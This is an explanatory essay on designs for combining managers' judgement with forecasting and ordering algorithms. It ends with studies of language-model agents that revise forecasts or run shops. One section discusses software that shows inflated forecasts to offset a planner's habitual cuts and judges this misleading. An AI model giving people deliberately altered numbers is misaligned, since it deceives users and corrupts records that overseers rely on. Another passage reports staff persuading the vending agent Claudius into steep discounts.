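People underuse algorithms even when nobody is putting pressure on them, which is evidence for a psychological cause. The online managers in the hiring experiment had no director to please and lost money by keeping their own decisions. Professionals make similar errors. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that the weighting errors described in the previous section kept AI predictions from improving radiologists' performance on average, whereas more information about the patient did improve it. These experiments show that psychology alone can cause the problem, but they can't show how much of the problem it causes in a company, because they removed the other possible causes.

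Office politics explains some patterns better than overconfidence does. Companies' planners raise forecasts more often than they lower them. Overconfidence alone gives them no reason to do so, but sales targets do. Optimism about their own products can also lead them to raise forecasts, so the direction of the changes doesn't show which explanation is right. The pressure from independent shop owners in the car-parts study also shows that people may depart from a recommendation without misjudging it. In a field experiment with a pharmaceutical company's sales force, Krakowski and colleagues (2025) found that AI could make performance worse if the company did not adapt its use of AI to how each person thinks. Interviews and similar evidence pointed to conflicting roles and unclear responsibilities, which are faults of the organisation.

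Neither side pays enough attention to effort as a further cause. Garcia and colleagues (2025) studied hotel managers who received price recommendations and could leave a price unchanged with almost no effort. The managers had valuable information that the algorithm lacked, but they updated prices too rarely and lost revenue. According to the editorial, letting the algorithm set prices would improve results substantially, even though it would discard the managers' information. On this explanation, the managers didn't get round to changing prices, rather than overrating themselves or giving in to a sales director.

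A company could separate misjudgement from politics by asking planners for two forecasts. Before the planning meeting, each planner would give researchers a confidential forecast, with a small reward for accuracy, and would later enter the official one as usual. Suppose that over many products the official forecasts average 540 units, the confidential ones 515 and actual demand 500. Planners then entered 25 units more than they believed, which suggests pressure or incentives, and believed 15 units too many, which is misjudgement. (Some of the 25 could be honest changes of mind after the meeting, so the researchers would also need to ask again, confidentially, afterwards.)

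Other tests lead to different predictions under the two explanations:

| Test | If misjudgement is the main cause | If incentives and politics are |
|---|---|---|
| Show randomly chosen planners their own record privately | Harmful overrides fall | Little changes |
| Replace a sales-based bonus with fixed pay for some teams | Little changes | Upward overrides fall |
| Hide the budget until planners have entered their forecasts | Depends on whether the budget acts as an anchor | Little changes if planners already know what their director wants |

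The last test shows why the two causes are hard to separate. A planner's forecast may match the budget because she is afraid to disappoint her director, or because the budget has shifted her judgement without her noticing, as service-level targets did in the experiment by Fahimnia and colleagues. In the second case, asking her would not help, because she would sincerely defend the number. Only a comparison with confidential forecasts from planners who had never seen the budget could show how much it had changed the others' beliefs.

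## Which ways of combining judgement and model work better than free overrides?

A free override lets a person replace the system's forecast with any other number. The new number combines what they know, such as the date of a festival, with their guesses about everything else, and the company has to accept or reject it as a whole. In other designs, the person provides a narrower input, or the system calculates how much weight to give what they enter.

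Free overrides are still the most common arrangement. *Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* (2025), a patent application, cites an industry survey in which 44.8% of respondents relied on them. Another 23.9% averaged a person's forecast with a model's, and 14.9% used software to correct people's forecasts for past bias.

### Half model, half manager

The simplest alternative is to average separate forecasts from the model and the manager. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) studied five business forecasting situations, and in all of them a combination of model and manager beat either alone. On average, combining raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for, by 0.09 over the better of the two. This was a 16% gain, which implies a rise from about 0.56 to 0.65. The gain is for combining in general. Blattberg and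 Hoch assessed equal weights separately, as a rule of thumb they called "nonoptimal but pragmatic".

An equal-weight average of the model's and the manager's forecasts is hard to beat when the two are about equally accurate and the company has few past forecasts to learn from. Suppose the model has a standard error of 10 units, the manager has one of 12, and their errors are independent. The ideal weight on the model is 0.59, which gives the combined forecast a standard error of 7.7, compared with 7.8 for equal weights. A company that estimates the weight from its own records won't get exactly 0.59, and with only 12 past forecasts, its combined forecast would have a standard error of about 8.1. It would need roughly 30 to do better than equal weights.

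Taking a simple average of the manager's and the model's forecasts fails if one is much less accurate than the other. If their errors are independent, the average beats the model alone only when the manager's standard error is less than 1.73 times the model's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 1.30 times.

Averaging also requires the manager to make her forecast before she sees the model's. If she adjusts the model's number instead, averaging the two forecasts halves her override. Halving the car-parts merchants' changes in the 2025 experiment would have lost 17% of the improvement in error variance. In the iced tea example, it would cut the planner's 480 to 446, even though only she knew about the festival.

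### Human-Guided Learning

A planner may know that a festival is coming without knowing how many bottles it will sell. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, propose a method called Human-Guided Learning, which asks her only about the event:

1. The system produces its baseline forecast.
2. The planner marks whether a special event will affect the week and, if the company tracks several kinds, which kind it is. She does not enter a quantity.
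3. The system estimates the effect of such events from past weeks and adjusts the forecast.
4. When the week is over, the system adds the result to its records and estimates the effect again.

The third step uses a regression, which finds the values of a, b and c that best fit past demand:

final forecast = a + b × baseline + c × event.

The event term is 1 if the planner has marked an event and 0 if she hasn't. Suppose the iced tea baseline is right on average in ordinary weeks, so that a is 0 and b is 1. If sales in the last three festival weeks were 60, 66 and 78 bottles above the baseline, c is their average, 68, and the forecast for next week is 412 + 68 = 480.

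In a closely related method, *Integrative Judgment Learning*, the planner does enter a quantity, and the regression estimates how much weight to give it. If she had added 100 bottles for each of those festivals, her figure would get a weight of 0.68 and the forecast would again be 480. The method resembles the correction for past bias described earlier.

The better method depends on whether the planner can tell a large event from a small one. Suppose large festivals add 100 bottles, small ones add 40, and both are equally common. Human-Guided Learning, which uses only a yes or no from the planner, adds 70 every time and is always 30 bottles out. A planner who enters 200 for large festivals and 80 for small ones doubles the true effect, but giving her quantities a weight of 0.5 makes both forecasts exactly right. If her quantities are unrelated to festival size, they only add noise, and a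 yes or no is more useful.

The patent application reprints the full study. In its laboratory experiment, 353 students at an American university forecast demand for 30 periods. Demand rose by five units a period, with a little noise, and special events added another 35 to 47 units. The system knew the trend exactly but had no information about the events. Participants received a warning before each event and saw how large it might be. The researchers scored only the periods with events, and divided each error by the average error of a naive forecast that repeats the previous period's demand:

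| Method | What the system received | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Integrative Judgment Learning | The size of the event | 0.31 |
| Human-Guided Learning | Whether there was an event | 0.31 |
| Free adjustment | A changed forecast | 0.38 |
| Half-and-half average | The person's own forecast | 0.43 |
| Event size added in full | The size of the event | 0.49 |
| Correction for past bias | The person's own forecast | 0.56 |

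The half-and-half average did poorly because the model missed every event completely, so averaging removed half the event's effect from even a perfect human forecast. The result for adding the event size in full is more surprising, because the researchers had expected this method to beat free adjustment. It also complicates the earlier advice to add only private information to the model's forecast. One possible reason for the result is that these participants could not see the model's forecast, so some may have included part of the trend in the figure that was added to it.

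The researchers then ran a noisier version in which 95 students adjusted forecasts freely, and afterwards calculated how the two learning methods would have performed using those adjustments. Free adjustment had an error of 0.89, against 0.60 for Human-Guided Learning and 0.47 for Integrative Judgment Learning. Human-Guided Learning probably did worse than Integrative Judgment Learning because the calculation treated any change as a sign of an event, so changing the forecast by two units counted the same as adding 60.

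The field evidence comes from a large retailer with a sophisticated machine-learning system, and covers almost four million weekly forecasts between February and September 2020. Planners chose a main reason for each adjustment from a list of ten. The researchers estimated a separate regression for each reason:

| Forecast | Scaled error | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 1.02 | 60.1% |
| Planners' free adjustments | 1.04 | 60.8% |
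| Integrative Judgment Learning | 0.96 | 58.6% |
| Human-Guided Learning | 0.96 | 58.2% |

The planners' adjustments made the forecasts slightly worse, yet both learning methods used the same adjustments to produce more accurate forecasts than the system's. More than half of the adjustments were for discounted prices, although the system already had data on promotions. This looks like the double counting found at the European grocery retailer, and a regression can correct it by learning to add little to the forecast for a "discount" adjustment. Human-Guided Learning was more accurate than Integrative Judgment Learning for the two most common reasons for adjustment, discounts and phantom inventory (stock that exists only in the records).

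The researchers did not report a regression that used the system's forecast alone, so the comparison can't separate the value of planners' information from the correction of the system's own bias. The regression could correct that bias without any help from planners, for example by shrinking forecasts that are always 10% too high. Planners' information probably explains part of the gain, because another analysis in the patent application found that human judgement helped to predict demand even after allowing for the machine forecast. But the system was new and the pandemic had just begun, so there may have been plenty of bias to correct.

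The researchers also calculated the field results from past records, so planners never worked with either method. Planners who had to tick a box instead of entering a number might tick it too often or stop looking for events. The applicants present the study as their own research and would benefit from the patent, which is another reason for an independent live trial.

### FIND

Human-Guided Learning requires recurring events that can be put on a list. If a buyer senses at a trade fair that a colour is going out of fashion, no item on the list matches that insight. *Managerial Insight and “Optimal” Algorithms* (Flicker, 2025) proposes a method for such cases called FIND, short for Forecast to Individualized Normative Distribution. The manager gives a single forecast, and the system uses her past forecasts to estimate how likely each level of demand is when she gives that number. It then calculates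 how much to order.

The company could instead ask her for the whole range of possible demand. But according to *Human judgment*, another chapter of the textbook on demand forecasting, the ranges people give tend to be too narrow, probably because they ignore or discount extreme cases.

The earlier newsvendor example shows what the conversion can achieve. Demand has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, a missing unit costs 6 and a surplus unit costs 2. Suppose the manager's forecasts also average 500, but she exaggerates. Demand averages 600 when she forecasts 700, and 400 when she forecasts 300. Given her forecast, demand has a standard deviation of 80 units.

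If she forecasts 700, the system halves the distance from 500 to get expected demand of 600. It then stocks the 75th percentile, which is 600 + 0.674 × 80, or about 654 units. If her forecasts and demand both follow bell curves, the average costs are:

| How the company sets the order | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Order exactly what the manager forecasts | 319 |
| Add the best fixed margin to her forecast | 254 |
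| Ignore her and always stock 567 units | 254 |
| Correct her forecast, then calculate the order | 203 |

Using her forecasts directly costs the company as much as ignoring her, even with the best margin. Using them with the correction saves 20%. A company that measured only her overrides could easily conclude that she knew nothing useful.

Flicker tested FIND in eight experiments, and it outperformed every other way of ordering he considered. The alternatives included participants' own orders and algorithmic benchmarks, according to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. In the last four experiments, participants received their hints about demand as images, colours and tones instead of numbers, and FIND worked equally well. A manager could therefore contribute information she cannot put into words, as long as her forecasts reflect it.

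All eight were experiments with an artificial ordering task. In a company, the method would need a record of each manager's forecasts, made in a consistent way. It can correct the forecasts of a manager who is always 10% too high, but it can't reliably do so if the manager is too high only before budget meetings, unless someone enters the meeting dates into the system.

### Overrides within limits

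A company can also allow overrides but limit their size. *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested the idea that people want some control over an algorithm's output. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) reports that giving people this control reduced their aversion. According to the 2018 paper's subtitle, being able to modify the algorithm "even slightly" is enough.

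Limiting how far planners can change a model's forecast may sacrifice a little accuracy but keep them from discarding the model altogether. Suppose a model's typical error is 50 units and a planner's is 100. If she can change the model's forecast by at most 20 units, the typical error cannot exceed 70, even if she always moves it in the wrong direction. This is still less than the error of 100 the company would face if she ignored the model and used her own forecast.

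But a limit on size also blocks some of the most useful overrides. With a limit of 5%, the iced tea planner could raise the forecast of 412 only to about 433, not to the 480 she needs for the festival. In the four British companies, large adjustments helped more than small ones, so a tight limit would have allowed only the less helpful ones. A limit would have made more sense at the European grocery retailer, where large increases were often inaccurate. Before setting a limit, a company should check how well its past overrides of each size and direction performed. It could also allow larger changes when the planner names an event the system has no data on.

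Companies can also limit where people intervene instead of how much they change. In the experiment by Revilla and colleagues, forecasters who could intervene at only two of the six steps produced the best two-week forecasts for established products.

### Guidance and feedback

Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025), in *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting*, studied supervisors who had to choose between an AI system's forecast and a planner's revised version. In the first experiment, supervisors saw how often planners' adjustments had improved forecasts overall. They were too optimistic and anchored on the average. In the second, supervisors saw the guidance broken down by the direction and size of the adjustment.

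Suppose half of all adjustments help, but 70% of large decreases do and only 35% of small increases. A supervisor who knows only the overall rate can't tell which adjustments to accept. With the detailed rates, she can accept large decreases and reject small increases unless she knows something about the product that justifies an exception. In the study, supervisors used the guidance more when it was more detailed, but only if the success rates were far apart. The published abstract doesn't report whether forecasts became more accurate. If supervisors only followed the success rates, software could do the job for them.

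Feedback on results was part of the solution at the fashion retailer Zara. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied managers there who received recommended prices for clearance sales and could override them. Managers who followed the recommendations in a pilot raised clearance revenue by almost 6%, according to IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations*, a summary from the business school where de Tejada Cuenca works. After Zara introduced the tool worldwide, managers sometimes ignored it more than half the time, cutting prices when it recommended no change or cutting them further than it recommended.

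Zara's managers were used to weekly stock reports and usually tried to sell what was left as soon as possible. The tool was designed to maximise revenue over the whole sale. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left. If it cuts the price to €40 now, it sells them all this week for €4,000. If it charges €60 this week and €40 next week, it sells 50 each week and takes €5,000. After the first week, the immediate cut looks better because it has cleared the stock and brought in €4,000, while waiting has left 50 coats unsold and brought in €3,000. The manager sees the benefit of waiting only if she compares revenue over the whole sale.

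Managers also overrode the tool more when they had too many recommendations to check. Zara revised its dashboards, gave managers feedback on their revenue and made that feedback easier to interpret. Managers then followed the tool more, especially those who had overridden it most. This is encouraging because the change addressed a specific reason for the overrides. However, IESE Insight gives no figure for the extra revenue. It does report that managers who overrode the tool more earned less, but unpopular stock might explain both.

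### When disagreement adds value

The designs described so far mostly try to reduce bad overrides. But in the loan experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025), evaluators contributed most when they overrode the algorithm after noticing contradictions in its output, so a company shouldn't try to eliminate overrides.

Suppose an algorithm makes the right decision on 80 of every 100 loans. An evaluator who overrides 10 of those decisions at random will, on average, correct two mistakes and create eight new ones. If she instead overrides 10 decisions where the algorithm's output contradicts itself, and seven of them are wrong, she corrects seven mistakes and creates three, which raises the number of right decisions from 80 to 84. She has to be good at finding the algorithm's mistakes, but she doesn't have to be better than it at judging loans in general.

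Atanassova, Khan and Khan (2026), in *When Should Your Team Override AI?*, propose that teams track two figures, the share of recommendations they override and the share of those overrides that are correct. For yes-or-no decisions, these figures are enough to calculate the gain in accuracy:

gain = override rate × (2 × override accuracy − 1).

For the evaluator above, this is 0.10 × (2 × 0.7 − 1) = 0.04, or four decisions in 100. Either figure alone can mislead. A team that overrides the model once a year, to correct an obvious mistake, has perfect override accuracy but contributes almost nothing.

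Accuracy is also the wrong measure when mistakes have different costs. If a default costs a lender nine times its profit on a repaid loan, the lender should refuse any loan with more than a 10% chance of default. If an evaluator refuses 10 loans that the algorithm approved, and two of them would have defaulted, she is wrong about eight but still saves the lender 2 × 9 − 8 = 10 times the profit on a repaid loan.

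### Recommendations that allow for overrides

Most optimisation software calculates its recommendations as if people will follow all of them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that this can leave a company worse off than it was without the software. In their model, a person follows each recommendation with probability θ, called the adherence level, and otherwise does what she has always done.

Suppose a shop usually orders a small batch of garden chairs, never discounts them and earns 100. The software recommends a large batch and a discount in July, which together would earn 110. A large batch without the discount would earn only 40, because many chairs would remain unsold. If the manager follows each recommendation 80% of the time, average profit is

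0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 40) = 96.8.

The shop would have done better without any advice. The large batch pays only if the manager is more than 86% likely to also discount. If the software accounts for her discounting less often than that, its best recommendation is the small batch.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that designing recommendations as if people will always follow them can cause an arbitrarily large loss. In their illustration, a plan that is slightly better than current practice when people follow it fully becomes worse than current practice if they follow it less than 95% of the time. In a simulation of machine repairs with an operator who never made repairs on her own initiative, ignoring how often she followed recommendations lost up to 13.34% of the achievable return. There was no loss if she followed at least 88% of them. With an operator who repaired the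 machine after a breakdown even without a recommendation, the largest loss was 4.01%.

These results concern linked decisions, where one choice changes what the next one can achieve. If a baker orders fresh rolls each morning and throws away the leftovers each night, no order affects the next, and the best recommendation is the same whether or not she will follow it. The results also depend on the assumption that the software has described the problem correctly, which means overrides can only do harm. That assumption fails when a manager has private information, and the company might lose that information if it planned around her overrides instead of asking about them.

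The strongest practical evidence comes from warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where software recommends a box size for each order. The software did not account for goods that fold or compress, so workers could sometimes use smaller boxes. Other workers used larger ones than recommended, perhaps to save effort. Sun and colleagues (2022) changed the recommendation for orders where workers were more than 50% likely to overrule it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that this cut overruling by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

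The slow price updates in the hotel study by Garcia and colleagues (2025), discussed earlier, raise a different problem, because software can get a better price by recommending a larger change than is needed. Suppose a manager acts only on recommended changes of €10 or more. Her room is priced at €100, and the right price is €108. If the software recommends €108, she leaves the price €8 too low. If it recommends €110, she accepts, and the price is only €2 too high.

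A company could avoid the exaggeration by letting the change to €108 take effect automatically unless the manager objects. She could still act on what she knows, such as that a conference has been cancelled, but the price would no longer depend on her finding time to approve it. Garcia and colleagues estimate that full automation would improve results substantially. This suggests that removing the effort of approving changes matters a good deal, but it doesn't show how well automatic changes would work if managers could still object.

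### Is advice chosen to steer people still honest?

A doctor may prescribe a slightly weaker once-a-day pill to a patient who keeps forgetting one he should take three times a day. Few people would call this dishonest if the doctor explains it. Recommending the small batch of chairs is similar, as long as the software presents it as the best plan given how the shop usually handles discounts. Labelling it the most profitable plan would be misleading, because the manager would never learn that she could earn 110 by changing her habits.

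Altering a forecast is harder to defend, because a forecast is a claim about what will happen. Suppose a planner always cuts the system's forecasts by 4%. The system's actual forecast is 500 units, but it shows 520 to offset her cut, and she lowers this to 499. The order is almost right, but anyone else who uses the 520, such as the finance department, gets a false number. The company's records also become misleading. If demand turns out to be 500, her override seems to have reduced the error from 20 units to one, although she only removed what the system had added.

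Such steering may not last, either. If the planner notices that the forecasts run high, she may start cutting them by 8%, and the system would have to inflate them further. The €110 recommendation has the same weakness, since a manager who knew it was exaggerated would discount it. Zara's revenue feedback doesn't, because it works by showing managers something true that they had overlooked. A useful test is whether the advice would still work if its user knew exactly how the system chose it.

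People may accept advice more often even when the advice has not improved. In a field experiment on investment advice by Yang and colleagues (2025), summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, human involvement made customers much more willing to take AI-based advice, especially on riskier investments. They were more willing because their trust increased, not because they thought the advice was better. They benefited because the advice was good, but the same trust could also have led them to accept bad advice.

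The safest arrangement for forecasts is to keep the system's unadjusted estimate in one field and any recommendation adjusted for the manager's habits in another, with the reason for the adjustment beside it. The manager can then see the unadjusted estimate, and an auditor can still measure how much accuracy her override added.

### The designs compared

No study has tested all these designs on the same forecasts, so their results don't give a ranking. The table shows what kind of evidence supports each one and when it is likely to work:

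| Design | Evidence | Conditions it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Half-and-half average | Five business forecasting situations | Similar accuracy, and forecasts made separately |
| Integrative Judgment Learning | Laboratory, and recalculated field records | Planners who can tell large events from small ones |
| Human-Guided Learning | Laboratory, and recalculated field records | Recurring events that planners label consistently |
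| FIND | Eight laboratory experiments | A record of each manager's forecasts, and known costs of shortage and surplus |
| Limited changes | Laboratory, on willingness to use an algorithm | A limit that still leaves room for real events |
| Guidance to supervisors | Two laboratory experiments, on use of the guidance | Success rates that differ clearly by type of adjustment |
| Clearer revenue feedback | Field, at Zara | Results that managers can compare over the whole sale |
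| Overrides prompted by contradictions | Field experiment on loans | Evaluators who can find the algorithm's mistakes |
| Adherence-aware recommendations | Theory and simulation, with a related field experiment at Alibaba | Linked decisions, and a good estimate of what people will do |
| Automatic price changes | Field data and an estimate, from hotels | Delays that cost more than the manager's information is worth |

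## Can language models take over the judgement step?

Planners improve on a good forecasting system mainly when they know something missing from its data, such as a festival or a supplier's strike. Much of this information exists as text, in emails, news reports and marketing plans. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can read that text, so it might be able to adjust the forecast in the planner's place. If it can also take actions, such as checking a calendar or placing an order, developers call it an *agent*.

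The main studies of agents in forecasting and ordering are preprints from 2026, published before peer review. Information about shops run by AI comes from the companies behind them and from journalists.

### An agent that revises ticket forecasts

*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* describes an agent built by researchers at the travel company Trip.com. They tested it on daily ticket sales for one popular air route in China. It works on a table with a row for each day and columns for actual sales, the baseline forecast and the final forecast:

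1. TimesFM, a pretrained model, produces the baseline from past sales alone, and the system copies it into the final column.
2. The agent looks for events in the forecast period. It can check a holiday calendar, retrieve sales from earlier years and read notes on how its past revisions turned out.
3. If the baseline already reflects an event, the agent leaves it alone. Otherwise it proposes a revision, with its evidence and a confidence level.
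4. The software checks the revision, applies it to the final column and logs it.

The agent can multiply the forecast over a range of dates, add to it, cap it, or replace the figures for particular days. It can't change past sales, the baseline or any date outside the forecast period, and the software can reject duplicate or conflicting changes. Because the baseline stays intact, the company can calculate the forecast value added (FVA) of every revision. But none of these rules limits the size of a revision. The agent is only instructed to check its own log for implausible changes.

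The clearest success came at Spring Festival in February 2026, when sales on this route drop sharply. The baseline forecast missed the drop, predicting between 842 and 1,449 sales a day in the paper's rescaled units. The agent found that daily sales had ranged from 347 to 523 during the same holiday in 2025, and replaced the baseline with those daily figures. This cut the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) for the holiday from 263% to 33%. Prophet, an established forecasting program that the researchers had given holiday dates, had an error of 156%.

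A longer test covered 126 days and four holidays. The paper reports the average error for the whole period and for each holiday, from which the last two rows follow:

| Average daily error | TimesFM baseline | Prophet | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 126 days | 260 | 183 | 186 |
| 20 holiday days | 558 | 342 | 85 |
| 106 other days | 204 | 153 | 205 |

The agent's whole advantage came from the holidays. On other days it kept the TimesFM baseline, and its error was a third larger than Prophet's. Using Prophet on ordinary days and the agent on holidays would have reduced the overall error to about 142, so a company should improve its baseline before paying for an agent to revise it.

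The holiday revisions also required little reading. The agent used a calendar and last year's sales, and a simple rule that copies last year's figures for the same holiday would have made similar changes. The researchers didn't compare the agent with such a rule or with a human planner. They acknowledge that they mainly tested calendar information and structured text, so the study can't show how well an agent would handle a rumour about a competitor.

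They also tested whether the agent's notes on earlier forecasts helped it in three ordinary weeks. In the second week, the notes slightly increased the average error, from 172 to 176. In the third, they reduced it from 93 to 60, because the agent could see that the baseline had recently been too low. Two comparisons are too few to judge the method, and raising a forecast because the last one was too low often misleads human planners.

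### Learning from past judgements

A forecast error can have several explanations. *JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a shop that sells more than forecast in a rainy week with a promotion. The promotion may have worked better than expected, or the rain may have kept fewer customers away. Trip.com's agent stores a short note on what happened, while JudgeCast tries to work out which judgement would have led to a better forecast and stores that.

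Before each forecast, a language model rates every known factor on a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, then turns the ratings into a number to add to the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 400 units, and the model rates the promotion as mildly positive and the rain as strongly negative, so it adds only 10. Sales turn out to be 460, which is 60 above the baseline. The model then generates four alternative sets of ratings and calculates the adjustment each would have produced. If a strongly positive promotion and mildly negative rain would have added 50, and no other set comes closer to 60, the system stores those ratings. For each later forecast, it retrieves the five most similar stored cases.

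The stored explanation may still be wrong, since other combinations of ratings could lead to the same number. Kwon and colleagues accept this and claim only that the stored judgements improve forecasts.

The researchers tested JudgeCast on electricity prices in five markets, electricity use, and daily sales at the drugstore chain Rossmann. It had the lowest errors on all seven datasets, and its mean squared error (MSE) averaged 16.7% below that of the best competing method. On the Rossmann data, its MSE was 29% below the baseline's.

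Reconstructing the judgements mattered a great deal. When the system instead kept its original judgements whenever they had improved the forecast, its MSE on the Rossmann data rose to 59% above the baseline's, possibly because it repeated judgements that had succeeded by luck. A company that trained an agent on its planners' successful overrides could have the same problem.

However, the baseline in these comparisons used only past values of the series being forecast. When the researchers gave the other factors directly to the forecasting model, it easily beat JudgeCast in the two electricity markets where they reported this comparison. In the German market, its MSE was 73, against 159 for JudgeCast. JudgeCast did better in both markets when the data for one factor were 12 hours out of step, and on three tasks, including Walmart's sales, where giving the model the factors directly hadn't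 helped. A company with reliable data on its promotions should therefore put them into the forecasting model first. The language model's ratings seem more useful when the data are unreliable.

Learning from past judgements also requires a record of what was known at the time. Suppose a company forecasts next week's sales on Wednesday and decides on Friday to run a promotion. If its records show only the dates of the promotion, a later reviewer may blame the forecaster for ignoring a promotion that nobody had planned yet. In *Phorecaster 365*, Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) propose a system for pharmaceutical sales that would record when each piece of information arrived, and keep the original forecast and every change a planner signed. They have tried parts of it only on one year of synthetic data, and state that they have not established real-world accuracy or operational benefit. The system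 also leaves the judgement to human planners, so it provides no evidence that a language model could replace them.

### Ordering with an algorithm, a language model and a person

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* compares all three. The researchers began without human participants and created 1,320 simulated ordering tasks, 600 based on H&M clothing sales and the rest on synthetic demand. In each period, the decision maker sees past demand, current stock and sometimes a product description, then places an order. The algorithm estimates the mean and standard deviation of demand from past data and orders enough to reach a target stock level.

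The score is the profit earned divided by the profit from meeting all demand with no stock ever left over. A score of 1 would therefore be perfect, and out of reach in practice. With the language model Gemini 3 Flash, the average scores were:

| Arrangement | All tasks | H&M products, predictable delivery | Unpredictable delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.445 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 | 0.488 | 0.353 |
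| Algorithm recommends, language model decides | 0.538 | 0.525 | 0.385 |
| Language model forecasts, algorithm calculates the order | 0.501 | 0.537 | 0.218 |

When delivery was unpredictable, one order in four never arrived. The algorithm kept counting these lost orders as stock on its way, so it ordered too little. The language model often detected that an order was missing. But a simple rule could also write off any order several periods late, so part of the language model's advantage comes from the algorithm's simplicity.

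When delivery was predictable, it worked best to have the language model forecast demand and the algorithm calculate the order. The language model was good at spotting a lasting rise or fall in demand. When demand varied around a constant average, it sometimes mistook noise for a change, and scored 0.653 against the algorithm's 0.802.

The language model was also poor at the newsvendor calculation. In some tasks a missing unit cost as much as a surplus one, and in others it cost 19 times as much, which should lead to much higher stock. Yet the language model on its own had stock left over in 74% of periods when the costs were equal and 76% when shortages cost more. For the algorithm, the share rose from 47% to 60%. This supports keeping the forecast separate from the order decision, because a formula can then account for the costs.

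The researchers then added people in a classroom experiment with 69 participants. Each person played up to three ordering games, with a different arrangement in each. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random and had registered their hypotheses in advance.

| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Person, with the algorithm's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model, with the algorithm's recommendation | 0.482 |
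| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, with both recommendations | 0.534 |

People did best when they saw both recommendations and made every decision themselves. They scored about 10% more than the person or the language model alone, whichever did better. Occasional guidance did not produce this gain. The researchers suggest that a stronger model, or a better way to pass on guidance, could change this.

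The average score can rise even if nobody working with a language model beats both the model's score and the score they would get alone. Weak players might copy the model's orders while strong players ignore them, so that everyone only matches the better of the two scores. The researchers tested for this by comparing the distributions of scores. For example, suppose 70% of people would score below 0.5 if each received the better of their own score and the model's. If only 40% score below 0.5 when working with the model, at least 30% must have beaten both. The estimated minimum share of people who beat both was 30%, 36% and 60% in the three games. These estimates are rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the lowest runs from 12% to 58%.

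People mostly made the same kinds of corrections that the language model had already added to the algorithm, adjusting for demand jumps, lost orders and the seasons. Their corrections helped because people and the language model missed different things. People would have less to correct if a stronger model detected every lost order.

The game left out some of the hardest parts of a planner's job. Players saw true demand even when they had run out of stock, so they never faced the bakery's problem of hidden demand. They managed one product at a time and had no sales director to please. They had no supplier to call for information that the language model lacked, so the experiment didn't test the main reason for keeping a planner.

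### Managers who ask ChatGPT

A manager can also keep the decision and use a language model as an adviser. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) summarises an experiment that *Harvard Business Review* published the same year. More than 300 managers and executives saw a chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast the price a month later. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss it in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

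| | Consulted ChatGPT | Talked to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | Up $5.11 | Down $2.20 |
| Accuracy after consulting | Worse | Better |
| Use of exact prices with decimals | More likely | Less likely |

The researchers treat exact prices as a sign of overconfidence, though some managers may simply have copied a figure from ChatGPT.

This experiment is weak evidence about language models in general. Everyone forecast the price of the same stock, Nvidia, so the more optimistic group would have looked better if the price had risen more steeply. The version of ChatGPT used had no live market data and is now more than a year old. The experiment also had no group that consulted both ChatGPT and colleagues, though many companies would do both.

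The direction of the error does fit other research. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models forecast that recent trends in a share's returns will continue, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic and their ranges too narrow. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) tested four newer AI systems and still found financial misconceptions and outdated or invented information, but the systems could beat the market with suitable guidance and supervision. Both are working papers.

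Share prices may be an unfair test of whether reading context helps. Investors have usually traded on public news already, so an adviser who reads the same news gains little. In the iced tea example, the system's forecast does not yet account for the festival, so an agent that found the announcement could improve the forecast.

### Agents that run shops

The start-up Andon Labs has gone much further by putting agents in charge of small businesses. In one of its first projects, with the AI company Anthropic, an agent called Claudius ran a vending business in Anthropic's office. It lost money at first, partly because staff persuaded it to give steep discounts. Anthropic then gave Claudius more tools and a second agent as its manager, with a tool for setting objectives. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder. Anthropic reduced the discounts without overriding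 them one by one, but it made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much the new manager contributed.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, with a budget of $21,000. By mid-May, the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Mona ordered too much bread on some days. On others it missed the order deadline, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

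A member of Andon Labs' staff blamed the agent's limited *context window*, the amount of text a language model can take into account at once. Old orders dropped out of it, and the agent bought more. In the inventory experiment, the software gave the language model the current stock and past demand before every order. An ordinary stock record could have prevented some of Mona's mistakes, so they are weak evidence of how well a language model can judge demand.

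Andon Labs' largest test is Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders leased the space for $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 to run the shop. They wanted to see what an agent can handle. Luna chooses the products and sets the prices, and it soon ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

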